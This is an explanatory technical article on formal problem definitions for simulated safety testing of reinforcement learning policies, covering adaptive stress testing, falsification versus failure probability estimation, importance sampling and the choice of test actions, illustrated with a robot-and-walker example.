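# Formal problem definitions for safety testing of reinforcement learning agents

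## The parts of a simulated safety test

Simulated safety testing is a method for finding dangerous behaviour in an automated system before it is used. A tester connects the system to a computer model of its surroundings and lets a second program control some of them, such as the path of a pedestrian or the strength of the wind. That program searches for events that lead to an accident. Engineers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance software, industrial robots and self-driving cars. Some of these systems follow hand-written rules, while others follow rules learned through training. The large neural networks that hold learned rules are very hard to check in any other way.

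The search program needs an exact problem to work on. A formal problem definition specifies mathematically what the program may control, where each run begins, what counts as an accident, and how to measure whether the search is getting closer to one.

### Policies, simulators and reinforcement learning

A *policy* is a rule that takes a state s, which describes the situation at one moment, and returns an action a = π(s). A learned policy is usually a neural network, and its response to a state depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network often receives only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image.

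A *simulator* is a program that takes the current state and everyone's actions and computes the state one time step later. Repeating this produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states in a run.

The *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical model for choosing actions step by step. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines it by five items: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. If a car's speed affects where it will be a moment later, the state must include the speed as well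 as the position.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high return by trial and error. These methods can work without a formula for P because the agent tries actions and observes what follows. A simulator can supply many such trials.

### Two agents in one simulation

Reinforcement learning researchers call anything that chooses actions an "agent", and a safety test of a learned policy contains two. The *system under test* is the learned policy, which has finished training and has a task, such as driving to a destination. The *test agent* controls part of the surroundings and searches for ways to make the system under test fail. Both may be neural networks, possibly trained with the same learning algorithm.

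The literature adds to the confusion by using "agent" inconsistently. *DreamTest* (2026), which presents a method for testing trained policies, uses the word for the policy under test. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the tester. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) calls the policy under test the victim and the tester the adversary.

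Each agent also has its own reward, and confusing the two makes testing less effective. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that existing test methods typically use the policy's own reward to guide the search. A well-trained policy earns high reward almost everywhere, so its reward gives the search little direction. The paper proposes trying the most difficult tasks first. The formulations in the rest of this section give the test agent a separate reward for creating danger.

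### A robot and a walker

For example, suppose a robot drives along a line of numbered cells. It starts in cell 0 and moves forward one cell per time step, unless a walker is on the line in the next cell, in which case it waits. The walker is level with cell 4 and starts two steps away from the line. At each time step, the walker waits, steps toward the line or steps back. Once the walker is on the line, "toward" means staying there. The robot and walker move at the same time, so the robot decides based on where the walker stood before the move. A run lasts four time steps. It is unsafe for the robot to enter cell 4 while the walker is on the line.

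The robot is the system under test, and the test agent moves the walker. The state is a pair of numbers, the robot's cell and the walker's distance from the line. Every run starts at (0, 2).

| Step | Run A: walker's action | Run A: state | Run B: walker's action | Run B: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (0, 2) | | (0, 2) |
| 1 | toward | (1, 1) | toward | (1, 1) |
| 2 | wait | (2, 1) | toward | (2, 0) |
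| 3 | wait | (3, 1) | wait | (3, 0) |
| 4 | toward | (4, 0), collision | wait | (3, 0), safe |

In run B the walker goes straight to the line, and the robot stops in front of the occupied cell. In run A the walker lingers one step away, so cell 4 is still empty when the robot decides, and the two collide when both enter it. Three choices at each of four steps give 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences, six of which end in a collision. In all six, the walker is one step from the line after step three and steps onto it at step four.

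The collisions depend on the rule that the robot and the walker move at the same time. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator executes the test agent's action first and then lets the system under test act. With that order, the robot would always decide after the walker had moved, so it would stop every time and none of the 81 sequences would cause a collision. A tester who keeps a simulator's default order of moves is therefore also choosing which failures can occur in the test.

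### The six-part definition

Huck and colleagues characterise a safety test that uses reinforcement learning by the tuple

⟨S, A, M, risk, s₀, Φ⟩

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | All states of the simulation | Pairs of robot cell and walker distance |
| A | The actions open to the test agent | Wait, toward, back |
| M | The dynamics: state and test action in, next state out | The movement rules, including the robot's policy |
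| risk | A function that gives each state a number, zero or higher, for how dangerous it is | For instance 1 for (4, 0) and 0 for every other state |
| s₀ | The state in which the simulation starts | (0, 2) |
| Φ | The safety specification, which labels each state safe or unsafe | Unsafe for (4, 0), safe for the rest |

The set A contains only the test agent's actions, because the robot's moves are part of M. The function Φ takes one state at a time. That is enough in the example because the robot can reach cell 4 only on the last step, so the state (4, 0) always means that the robot has just driven in while the walker was there. If the robot's route ended in cell 4 and the run continued after it arrived, the walker could also step into the parked robot, and the label would then cover a case that the rule was not meant to cover.

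The goal is to find a sequence of test actions whose trajectory contains at least one unsafe state, though testers may instead want the most likely failure or the probability of failure. The risk function supplies the test agent's reward and is not part of the goal. The tuple does not specify a reward, and adding one makes the search a Markov decision process that a learning algorithm can work on. The risk function in the table meets the definition but would be nearly useless, because it stays at zero until the collision has happened.

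### Why the definition fits a learned policy

Huck and colleagues tested a mobile factory robot with no learned components. Its model predictive controller repeatedly forecast the movements of the robot and a nearby worker and calculated the next command from the forecast. Laser scanners could override the controller and stop the robot. The test agent steered a simulated worker.

Their definition carries over to a learned policy in one step. Let F stand for the physics of the simulator, which needs both the test action a and the action b of the system under test to compute the next state: s′ = F(s, a, b). If the system under test is a policy π with fixed weights, its action is b = π(s), and so

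M(s, a) = F(s, a, π(s)).

To the test agent, the policy being tested is part of the environment's dynamics. The trained network responds to the walker's moves, just as a conventional controller or a set of brakes would.

Gleave and colleagues apply the same reduction to a two-player game. They hold one player's policy fixed, which turns the game into a single-player Markov decision process. More recent work on attacks against trained policies, such as *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also relies on this reduction. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of fixed weights as realistic because standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

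Their experiments show how much a search can find this way. In one simulated game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary trained blocker beat a particular runner in 47% of games. A blocker trained specifically against that runner, whose policy was frozen, won 86% without ever standing up, and its training took less than 3% as many steps as the runner's. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the fault lay in how the runner's policy reacted to an odd-looking opponent. The game had no safety specification, but the test agent's problem has the same form.

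The weights must stay fixed, because a policy that keeps learning changes M from run to run. *DreamTest* deals with a case of this in testing methods that learn from the log of the policy's own training. The log records situations in which the policy failed at the time, but some of those records are out of date by the end of training, so *DreamTest* runs the situations again with the final policy. Some networks also carry information from one step to the next, and S must include that information because it influences their actions. Lee and colleagues allow for this by building the simulation state from the internal state of the system under test and the state of its environment.

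### The five-part version of 2020

An earlier definition from the same research group had no risk metric. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, wrote the problem as

⟨S, U, A, φ, s₀⟩.

Here S, A and s₀ mean the same as before. The small φ is the transition function, s′ = φ(s, a), and serves the same purpose as M. It is easily confused with the capital Φ in the 2023 paper, which is the safety specification. U is the set of unsafe states. It is equivalent to Φ, since a state is in U exactly when Φ labels it unsafe. For an industrial robot cell, U contained every state in which the robot was moving and the distance between human and robot was zero.

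The user can write that condition on one line without knowing which complete configurations of arm, worker and sensors satisfy it, or which actions lead to them. The 2020 paper therefore describes U as known only implicitly, and the search is meant to find such configurations and the actions that lead to them.

The 2020 work rewarded its search algorithm with a measure of danger computed from distance and robot speed, but it treated this measure as part of the search procedure, not of the problem. That older arrangement has some merit, because changing the risk metric affects only which failures a search is likely to find, while changing U or Φ changes the set of failures itself. Two teams whose tests differ only in the risk metric are therefore looking for the same failures, and their results are comparable in a way that they would not be after a change to Φ.

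### When the same actions give different results

Both definitions assume that the system under test reacts deterministically, meaning that the same test actions from the same initial state always produce the same trajectory. One run is therefore enough to determine whether a sequence is a failure, and an engineer can replay that run to study it.

Driving simulators are often not deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, between runs with identical initial conditions and events. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of their test scenarios in CARLA gave different verdicts when repeated, compared with only 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator.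 The driving systems and scenarios also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulators alone. The driver in MetaDrive was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which shows that tests of a learned policy can be almost perfectly repeatable.

A simulated test can give different results on repeated runs even if one of the system's components is deterministic. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Apollo, an open-source driving system whose planning module always gives the same output for the same input. The modules around it run in real time and exchange messages at slightly varying times, so the planner's input changes from run to run. In one scenario the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 simulations, so a tester who ran it once would most likely have recorded a pass. Of the 6,158 scenarios studied, 187 had collisions in some runs but not in others.

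A policy can be random even when its weights are frozen. The humanoids of Gleave and colleagues draw their actions from a probability distribution. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) includes a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and generates movements from random noise. If all the randomness comes from a generator that the tester controls, the tester can make the runs repeatable by fixing the generator's starting number, called the seed. Variation from parallel computing inside a game engine is much harder to remove.

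Without determinism, each sequence has only a probability of failure. Suppose the robot in the example overlooks a walker in the next cell one time in ten. Run B, which was safe before, now ends in a collision one time in ten. A tester who repeats it ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no collision. The search also becomes less reliable, because a single run may rank a harmless sequence above a dangerous one. Valle and colleagues, who work on cutting failing tests down to their essential events, replaced the single verdict with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. The plain version of this method required too much computation for long simulations, so they postponed most of the repetition until a shortened test looked promising. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they had fewer irrelevant events to add variation.

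### Search and proof

Even with perfect determinism, a search can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. Formal verification tries to show safety by building a mathematical model of the system and either proving that a safety property holds in every possible run or finding a run in which it does not. This is easy for the robot and the walker, because anyone can check all 81 sequences. The robot cell of 2020 allowed 30 actions at each of eight steps, which makes 30⁸, or about 656 billion, sequences from a single initial state, and each search there tried at most 200. Proof methods can avoid listing every sequence, but they also become harder to apply as systems grow. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights,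 but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Search needs only the ability to run the simulation, but it can miss failures. Huck and colleagues deliberately built a safety flaw into each of three versions of their cell, and in one version one of their guided search methods missed the hazard in two of ten attempts and the other missed it in one of ten. The Stanford AI Lab's overview of these methods lists as an open question how much confidence a tester may draw from a search that finds no failure.

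## Deciding what the search should find

The six-part definition requires the search to find only one failure. That is enough for an engineer who wants to see a fault and repair it. An authority deciding whether to allow a car on public roads needs to know how often the car will crash, which is a different problem. A method that does well on one of these problems can give a misleading answer to the other.

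### Three goals and the decisions they serve

Corso and colleagues define three goals. Let x be the full sequence of test actions in a run, f(x) the trajectory it produces, and ψ the set of trajectories that satisfy the safety specification. A run is a failure when f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

The other two goals need a *likelihood model* p(x), a probability distribution that says how often each sequence would occur in real operation. *Most likely failure analysis* looks for the failure that this model ranks highest:

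maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often a run fails when the test actions follow the model:

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over sequences drawn from p. If the number of possible sequences is finite, P_fail is the sum of p(x) over all failures. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing safety-critical systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate tasks.

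Falsification suits development. Engineers can replay a single failure, change the system and search again, and the search can stop at the first success.

Knowing the most likely failure helps testers decide what to repair first. Adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues' method, searches for this failure. Testers still use the method, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. The search has no natural stopping point, because a more likely failure may always remain undiscovered.

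The probability of failure matters most for approval. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. The main safety measure was the probability that two aircraft in an encounter come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In about six million simulated encounters, this probability was 0.00017 with ACAS X and 0.00022 with its predecessor, TCAS. The lower probability is a reason to replace TCAS, but it doesn't show why near collisions still happen with ACAS X. The search for likely failures explained some of them. In one, three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages and were then all told to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating in height. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

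### The three goals in the example

Suppose that at each time step the walker waits with probability 0.8, steps toward the line with probability 0.1 and steps back with probability 0.1, regardless of its earlier moves. The six sequences that end in a collision fall into two groups.

| First three actions, in any order | Fourth action | Sequences | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
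| toward, wait, wait | toward | 3 | 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0064 | 0.0192 |
| toward, toward, back | toward | 3 | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

A falsification search may return any of the six failing sequences, regardless of how likely each one is. It could return a run in which the walker steps back once and then walks straight into the robot's path, although run A (toward, wait, wait, toward) is 64 times as likely. A search for the most likely failure returns one of the three sequences that tie at a probability of 0.0064 each, or about one run in 156. The total probability of failure is 0.0192 + 0.0003 = 0.0195, or about one run in 51.

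### What the most likely failure bounds

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gives two reasons to look for the most likely failure. It can reveal how a system fails, and because no other failure is more likely, "it provides a bound on the likelihood of failures".

The bound holds for each sequence separately. No failure in the example has a probability above 0.0064, but the probability of a collision is three times that, because the walker can cause one in several ways. To get an upper bound on P_fail, the tester would have to multiply 0.0064 by the number of failures, which gives 0.0384. A tester who doesn't know that number has to assume that all 81 sequences might fail, which raises the bound to 0.52. For the robot cell, with its 656 billion sequences, the same calculation would usually give a number far above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

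The gap tends to widen in longer runs. Suppose the walker crosses at cell 10 instead of cell 4 and the run lasts ten steps, with everything else unchanged. The most likely failures each contain eight waits and two steps toward the line, and each has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0017, about a quarter of the earlier figure. But there are nine such failures and many less likely ones, and the total probability of a collision rises to 0.0227. A tester who compared the two crossings by their most likely failures would wrongly conclude that the one at cell 10 is safer.

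Looking only at the most likely failure can also hide the effect of a repair. If engineers changed the robot so that one of the three most likely sequences no longer caused a collision, P_fail would fall by a third, to 0.0131, but the probability of the most likely failure would stay at 0.0064.

The probability of the most likely failure is a lower bound on P_fail, because P_fail is at least as large as the probability of any one failure. If the safety requirement is that the robot collides in fewer than one run in 1,000, a single failure with probability 0.0064 is enough to reject it.

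### Continuous test actions and the choice of units

These probabilities exist because the walker has only three actions. A pedestrian's speed or the error in a sensor reading can take any value in a range, and any exact value has probability zero. The likelihood model then supplies a *density*, which is a probability per unit of whatever the action measures, such as per metre. Lee and colleagues define the likelihood of a path as the product of the densities at its steps:

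p(a₁ | s₀) × p(a₂ | s₁) × … × p(a_T | s_{T−1}).

The earlier bound is meaningless here because a density can exceed 1 and even the most likely single path has probability zero. The likelihoods of paths with different numbers of steps also can't be compared, because their units differ. If each action is one distance in metres, a two-step path has a likelihood per square metre and a three-step path has one per cubic metre.

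For example, suppose the walker can move any distance in a step. Failure P takes two steps, each with a density of 0.5 per metre, and failure Q takes three steps, each with a density of 0.8 per metre.

| | Likelihood in metres | Likelihood in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Failure P | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.005² = 0.000025 |
| Failure Q | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.008³ = 0.000000512 |

Q is more likely than P when measured in metres but less likely when measured in centimetres, though the walker's behaviour is the same. Two failures of equal length keep their order, because a change of units multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor.

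This problem affects published comparisons. Lee and colleagues report one near collision after 40 seconds with a density of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and another after 50 seconds with a density of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. They describe the 40-second case as more likely. Their simulation advances once per second. Suppose the density at each step covers one quantity measured in feet. Converting it to metres multiplies the density by 3.28 at every step, so the longer run, with ten more steps, gains an extra factor of 3.28¹⁰, or more than 140,000. The original gap was a factor of about 68,000, so the 50-second case would now have about twice the density of the 40-second case and would be ranked as more likely.

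A tester can avoid the problem by comparing only failures of the same length, or by dividing each density by the highest density possible at that step, which cancels the units. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* does something similar when it tests a car at a crosswalk. It scores each action by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the action lies from the average relative to the normal spread. In its test of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, it uses the logarithm of the density, so the scores still depend on the units. Failure probability doesn't, because integrating the density over all the failures gives the same number in any units.

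### Whether likelihood should count at all

Lee and colleagues include likelihood because a search that is allowed to use extreme events can make almost any system fail. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for any driver or driving program to avoid a crash. A falsification search that finds this case has technically succeeded, but engineers can't use the result. Weighting failures by likelihood ranks such cases lower.

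Huck and colleagues made the opposite choice in their 2020 test of the robot cell. They started from the adaptive stress testing algorithm and removed the part of the reward that depends on probability, because they wanted to find even improbable hazards. This is reasonable because their safety condition rules out all contact with a moving robot. If a worker can reach the moving arm by leaning around a fence, the cell violates that condition even if hardly any worker would do it. The standard for such cells also requires a risk assessment that first identifies the hazards, and a search that discards rare ones would leave them out before anyone had judged them.

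Using likelihood also makes the search results depend on the accuracy of the probability model. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived toward another. They judged these cases to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. In the robot example, suppose the walker actually waits with probability 0.7 and steps toward the line with probability 0.2. The probability of a collision is then 0.0612, three times the original estimate. The same six sequences still fail, so the result of a falsification search is still valid.

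The two positions suit different kinds of safety condition. Where something must never be possible, as in the robot cell, even a rare failure is a violation, so the tester can list the hazards before considering how likely they are. On a road, other people can always force an accident, so the tester needs some measure of how plausible their behaviour is. A tester who drops the likelihood model there must still use judgement to exclude absurd behaviour by limiting what the test agent may do.

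### Importance sampling

The direct way to estimate P_fail is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws N sequences from the likelihood model, runs them and calculates the fraction that fail. When failures are rare, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(N × P_fail). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 5,000 runs in the robot example, but would take 100 million for a system that fails once in a million runs.

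*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making failures more common during the test and then correcting for the change. The tester draws sequences from another distribution q, the *proposal*, and multiplies each failure by a weight, p(x)/q(x). Corso and colleagues give the estimator as

P̂_fail = (1/N) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}.

Suppose that in the test the walker waits with probability 0.5, steps toward the line with probability 0.4 and steps back with probability 0.1. Each of the three likeliest failures now has probability 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04 and therefore gets the weight 0.0064/0.04 = 0.16. Each of the other three has probability 0.4³ × 0.1 = 0.0064 and the weight 0.0001/0.0064 = 0.0156. A typical set of 100 runs would contain 12 collisions of the likelier kind and two of the other, so the estimate would be

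(12 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.0156)/100 = 0.0195.

Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation would produce only about two collisions in 100 runs. The proposal reaches the same accuracy with about a seventh of the runs.

More collisions don't always improve the estimate. The table below adds a third walker, who almost always steps toward the line. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value of 0.0195.

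| Probabilities of wait, toward, back | Share of runs that collide | Standard error with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 (the likelihood model) | 2% | 0.0138 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 14% | 0.0052 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 17% | 0.0137 |

The third walker collides most often but barely improves accuracy. Nearly all its collisions are of the improbable kind, with two steps toward the line and one step back before the last step. This proposal makes each of those sequences 512 times as common as in the model, but it makes the three sequences that matter most no more common. In 50 runs, there is a 38% chance that none of those three appears. In that case, the tester would typically see about eight collisions and estimate P_fail at about 0.0003, less than a sixtieth of the true value.

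*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The paper estimates how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, and it looks for a proposal distribution that makes every failing output more common by a similar factor. Otherwise a few failures can have very large weights and dominate the estimate whenever one is sampled.

A proposal that gives some failures no chance of occurring is even worse. If the walker in the test never stepped back, the estimate would settle at 0.0192 however many runs the tester added, because three of the six failures could never occur. The estimate omits only a small part of the failure probability here, but it could omit most of it in a system whose main fault depends on the excluded behaviour. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, prevents this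 by mixing the original distribution into the proposal. If a tenth of the test runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and every possible failure has some chance of appearing.

The best possible proposal is

q*(x) = p(x) × 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} / P_fail.

It draws only failures, in proportion to how likely they are. In the example, it would choose each of the three likeliest sequences 32.8% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. Every weight would be 0.0195, so a single run would give the exact answer. A tester can't build it directly because its formula contains P_fail, the number the tester is trying to find. Practical methods therefore approximate the distribution.

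Corso and colleagues describe an approximation that works one step at a time. Its proposal multiplies the normal probability of each action by the probability of failure from the next state, then divides by the probability of failure from the current state. In the example, the probability of a collision is 0.066 after the walker's first step toward the line, 0.016 after a wait and 0.001 after a step back. The ideal proposal therefore chooses "toward" as the first move with probability 0.1 × 0.066/0.0195 = 0.34, instead of the usual 0.1. In a large system these failure probabilities are unknown, but an algorithm can learn to estimate them for the states it visits, much as reinforcement learning estimates future reward.

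### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to improve the proposal. The established *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of sequences, keeps the most dangerous ones, fits a simple distribution to them and repeats. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses it to concentrate its questions where a language model tends to make mistakes. The method works poorly when a system fails in several unrelated ways, because a single simple distribution covering two groups of failures puts many samples in the safe region between them. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses this with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that converts simple random numbers into test sequences. It searches over these numbers because a proposal there can match the separate failure regions more closely.

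Long runs also require estimating many parameters. A run of 50 steps with two disturbances per step has 100 disturbance values, and a normal distribution over them has 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several distributions that each vary mainly along a few directions, so they need far fewer parameters. Its tests include a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

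*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into more common stages, so there is no need to write down a proposal. In the robot example, the walker has a 0.195 probability of being one step from the line after three steps and then a 0.1 probability of stepping onto it, for a product of 0.0195. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses an adaptive version. At each stage, it discards the samples furthest from the rare event, copies the rest and randomly varies the copies. At the end, it multiplies the estimated probabilities of the stages. This works only with a score that distinguishes near failures from safe runs.

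An estimate used for approval also needs a margin of error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives limits on the error that hold with a chosen confidence after a finite number of samples. Some methods serve several goals. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fit a fast-to-run statistical model that predicts where the system fails, and use it both to find failures and to estimate their probability.

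Other researchers try to sample from q* itself, which shows how failures usually happen. They often use diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into samples resembling their training data. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method at a simulated road intersection. The diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method 0.64 on how closely their samples matched real Monte Carlo failures. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two outlying groups and too many from a rare group in the middle. Diffusion models are slow because they refine each sample in many steps. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained one-step models to imitate samplers that needed 1,000 steps, with similar sample quality in three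 of four scenarios.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two of these approaches to a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while the test agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Monte Carlo simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a diffusion-based sampler did so in 3.1%.

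For falsification, adaptive stress testing was clearly the better choice, at about two cents of computing per collision compared with 52 cents. But it did worse at its own stated goal of finding likely failures. Its collisions had an average log-likelihood of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion sampler, and they mostly repeated one pattern, including errors that weren't needed to cause the crash. These log-likelihoods are sums that stop at the moment of collision, so differences in run length may account for part of the gap. The paper also found that the diffusion sampler's failures were about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs, but this is harder to interpret because the Monte Carlo sums cover whole runs.

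Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is the truck's probability of failure, because both methods changed the distribution of the errors to produce collisions and the paper doesn't weight the results back to the original distribution. Only the 2,000 ordinary runs estimate that probability directly, and they are too few to measure it if it is very small.

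## Choosing what the test agent may do

In the truck test, the test agent added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position. It could not make that vehicle brake, so it could never have found a collision caused by sudden braking. The set of test actions, A in the six-part definition, limits which failures a search can find, however long it runs.

The ship test in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* shows how much this choice matters. The collision avoidance system under test can respond to only one other ship at a time. The test agent can expose this weakness because it steers two ships. An earlier version of the method steered only one ship and produced near collisions but no collision.

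### Kinds of test action

Many test agents move other actors. Huck and colleagues' simulated worker combines five walking movements (forward, or a turn of 45° or 90° to either side) with six upper-body positions, such as upright or bent to the left, for a total of 30 test actions. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the test agent drives another car, and the tester can set how strongly that car interferes with the car under test.

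A test action can also be a physical force. In one example, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* tests a neural network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. At each time step, the test agent adds a force δF to the network's push. The run fails if the pole tilts too far or the cart moves too far from its starting point.

Other test actions add errors to sensor readings. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses both movement and sensor error in a test where a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk. At each time step the test agent chooses six numbers for each pedestrian:

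(a_x, a_y, n_vx, n_vy, n_x, n_y).

The test agent controls the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's velocity and position. The paper also mentions road friction and the paths of other cars as possible test actions.

A test with only one kind of disturbance can give a misleading comparison between systems. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) subjected three robot navigation models to motion they had not commanded. Under a disturbance named "veer", OmTrackVLA lost 80% of its normal success rate and Uni-NaVid lost 54%. Under another, named "current", Uni-NaVid did worst of the three, losing 66%. Testers who used different disturbances would therefore have disagreed about which of these two models was more robust.

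A search can also miss failures because the simulator fixes something that varies in reality. In Lee and colleagues' aircraft tests, the search controlled how pilots flew when they had no instruction from the collision avoidance system. After a first instruction, a pilot carried on as before for five seconds and then always obeyed. The search found near collisions in which a pilot at first flew against the instruction, but it could not find any in which a pilot never obeyed. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search also could not find failures caused by it, although the paper lists sensor noise among the reasons why near collisions can't be eliminated.

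### Random seeds for a simulator that hides its state

To choose a movement, a force or a sensor error directly, the test agent must be able to tell the simulator what to do. Some simulators don't allow this, or don't reveal their current state. Lee and colleagues received the collision avoidance software as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. Their solution was to let the test agent choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A search then works as follows:

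1. Reset the simulator to its initial state.
2. Choose a seed and give it to the random number generator.
3. Advance the simulator by one time step. It uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the likelihood model and calculates the next state.
4. Read the simulator's three outputs: the likelihood of that disturbance, a flag that shows whether a failure has occurred, and the *miss distance*, which measures how close the run is to a failure.
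5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run fails or reaches its time limit.
6. To return to an earlier state, reset the simulator and replay the seeds that led there.

The test agent never needs to see the state, because the list of seeds used so far identifies it. The list also lets an engineer replay a failure.

In the robot example, a generator could have ten seeds, of which eight make the walker wait, one makes it step toward the line and one makes it step back. Four time steps give 10⁴ = 10,000 possible seed sequences, and 195 of them end in a collision. That fraction equals the earlier failure probability of 0.0195 because choosing seeds at random is the same as drawing actions from the likelihood model.

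A search over seeds therefore tends to try ordinary behaviour and may never try a rare event. If only one seed in a million made the walker sprint, a search of a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss it. Seeds also have no meaningful order. Seed 41 may produce a gentle turn and seed 42 a steep dive, so the search can't improve a promising run by changing its seed slightly. Lee and colleagues use a tree search, which needs no such order.

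Replaying seeds takes computing time, because returning to step 40 means simulating 40 steps again. It also fails in a game engine whose runs vary even with a fixed seed.

Lee and colleagues ran two simulators at once from the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, so both drew the same disturbances for as long as the two systems behaved alike. This let them search for encounters that ended in a near collision with one system but not the other.

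Another way to deal with a hidden state is to give the test agent a memory. In the ship test, separate programs simulate parts of the ship, such as the engine and the rudder, and expose only some of their values. The test agent is a neural network that retains information from earlier observations. It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations, compared with 58 for a similar network without memory, though part of this difference could be due to chance.

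### Number of actions, step length and horizon

With |A| possible actions at each of T steps, there are |A|ᵀ sequences, which is why the robot cell had 656 billion (6.6 × 10¹¹) of them. Each of the worker's movements lasted 0.2 seconds, so a whole run of eight movements covered only 1.6 seconds. The table shows how the number of sequences would change with other choices for the same 1.6 seconds.

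| Version of the robot cell test | Actions | Steps | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action lasts 0.4 seconds | 30 | 4 | 810,000 |
| As tested, 0.2 seconds | 30 | 8 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Five arm positions added | 150 | 8 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Each action lasts 0.1 seconds | 30 | 16 | 4.3 × 10²³ |

Huck and colleagues left out arm movements because they expected them to make the search space too large. Instead, they calculated the space the worker's arms could reach and checked whether the moving robot entered it. This covers every arm position without adding test actions, but it is pessimistic because it assumes the arm is always where the robot could hit it.

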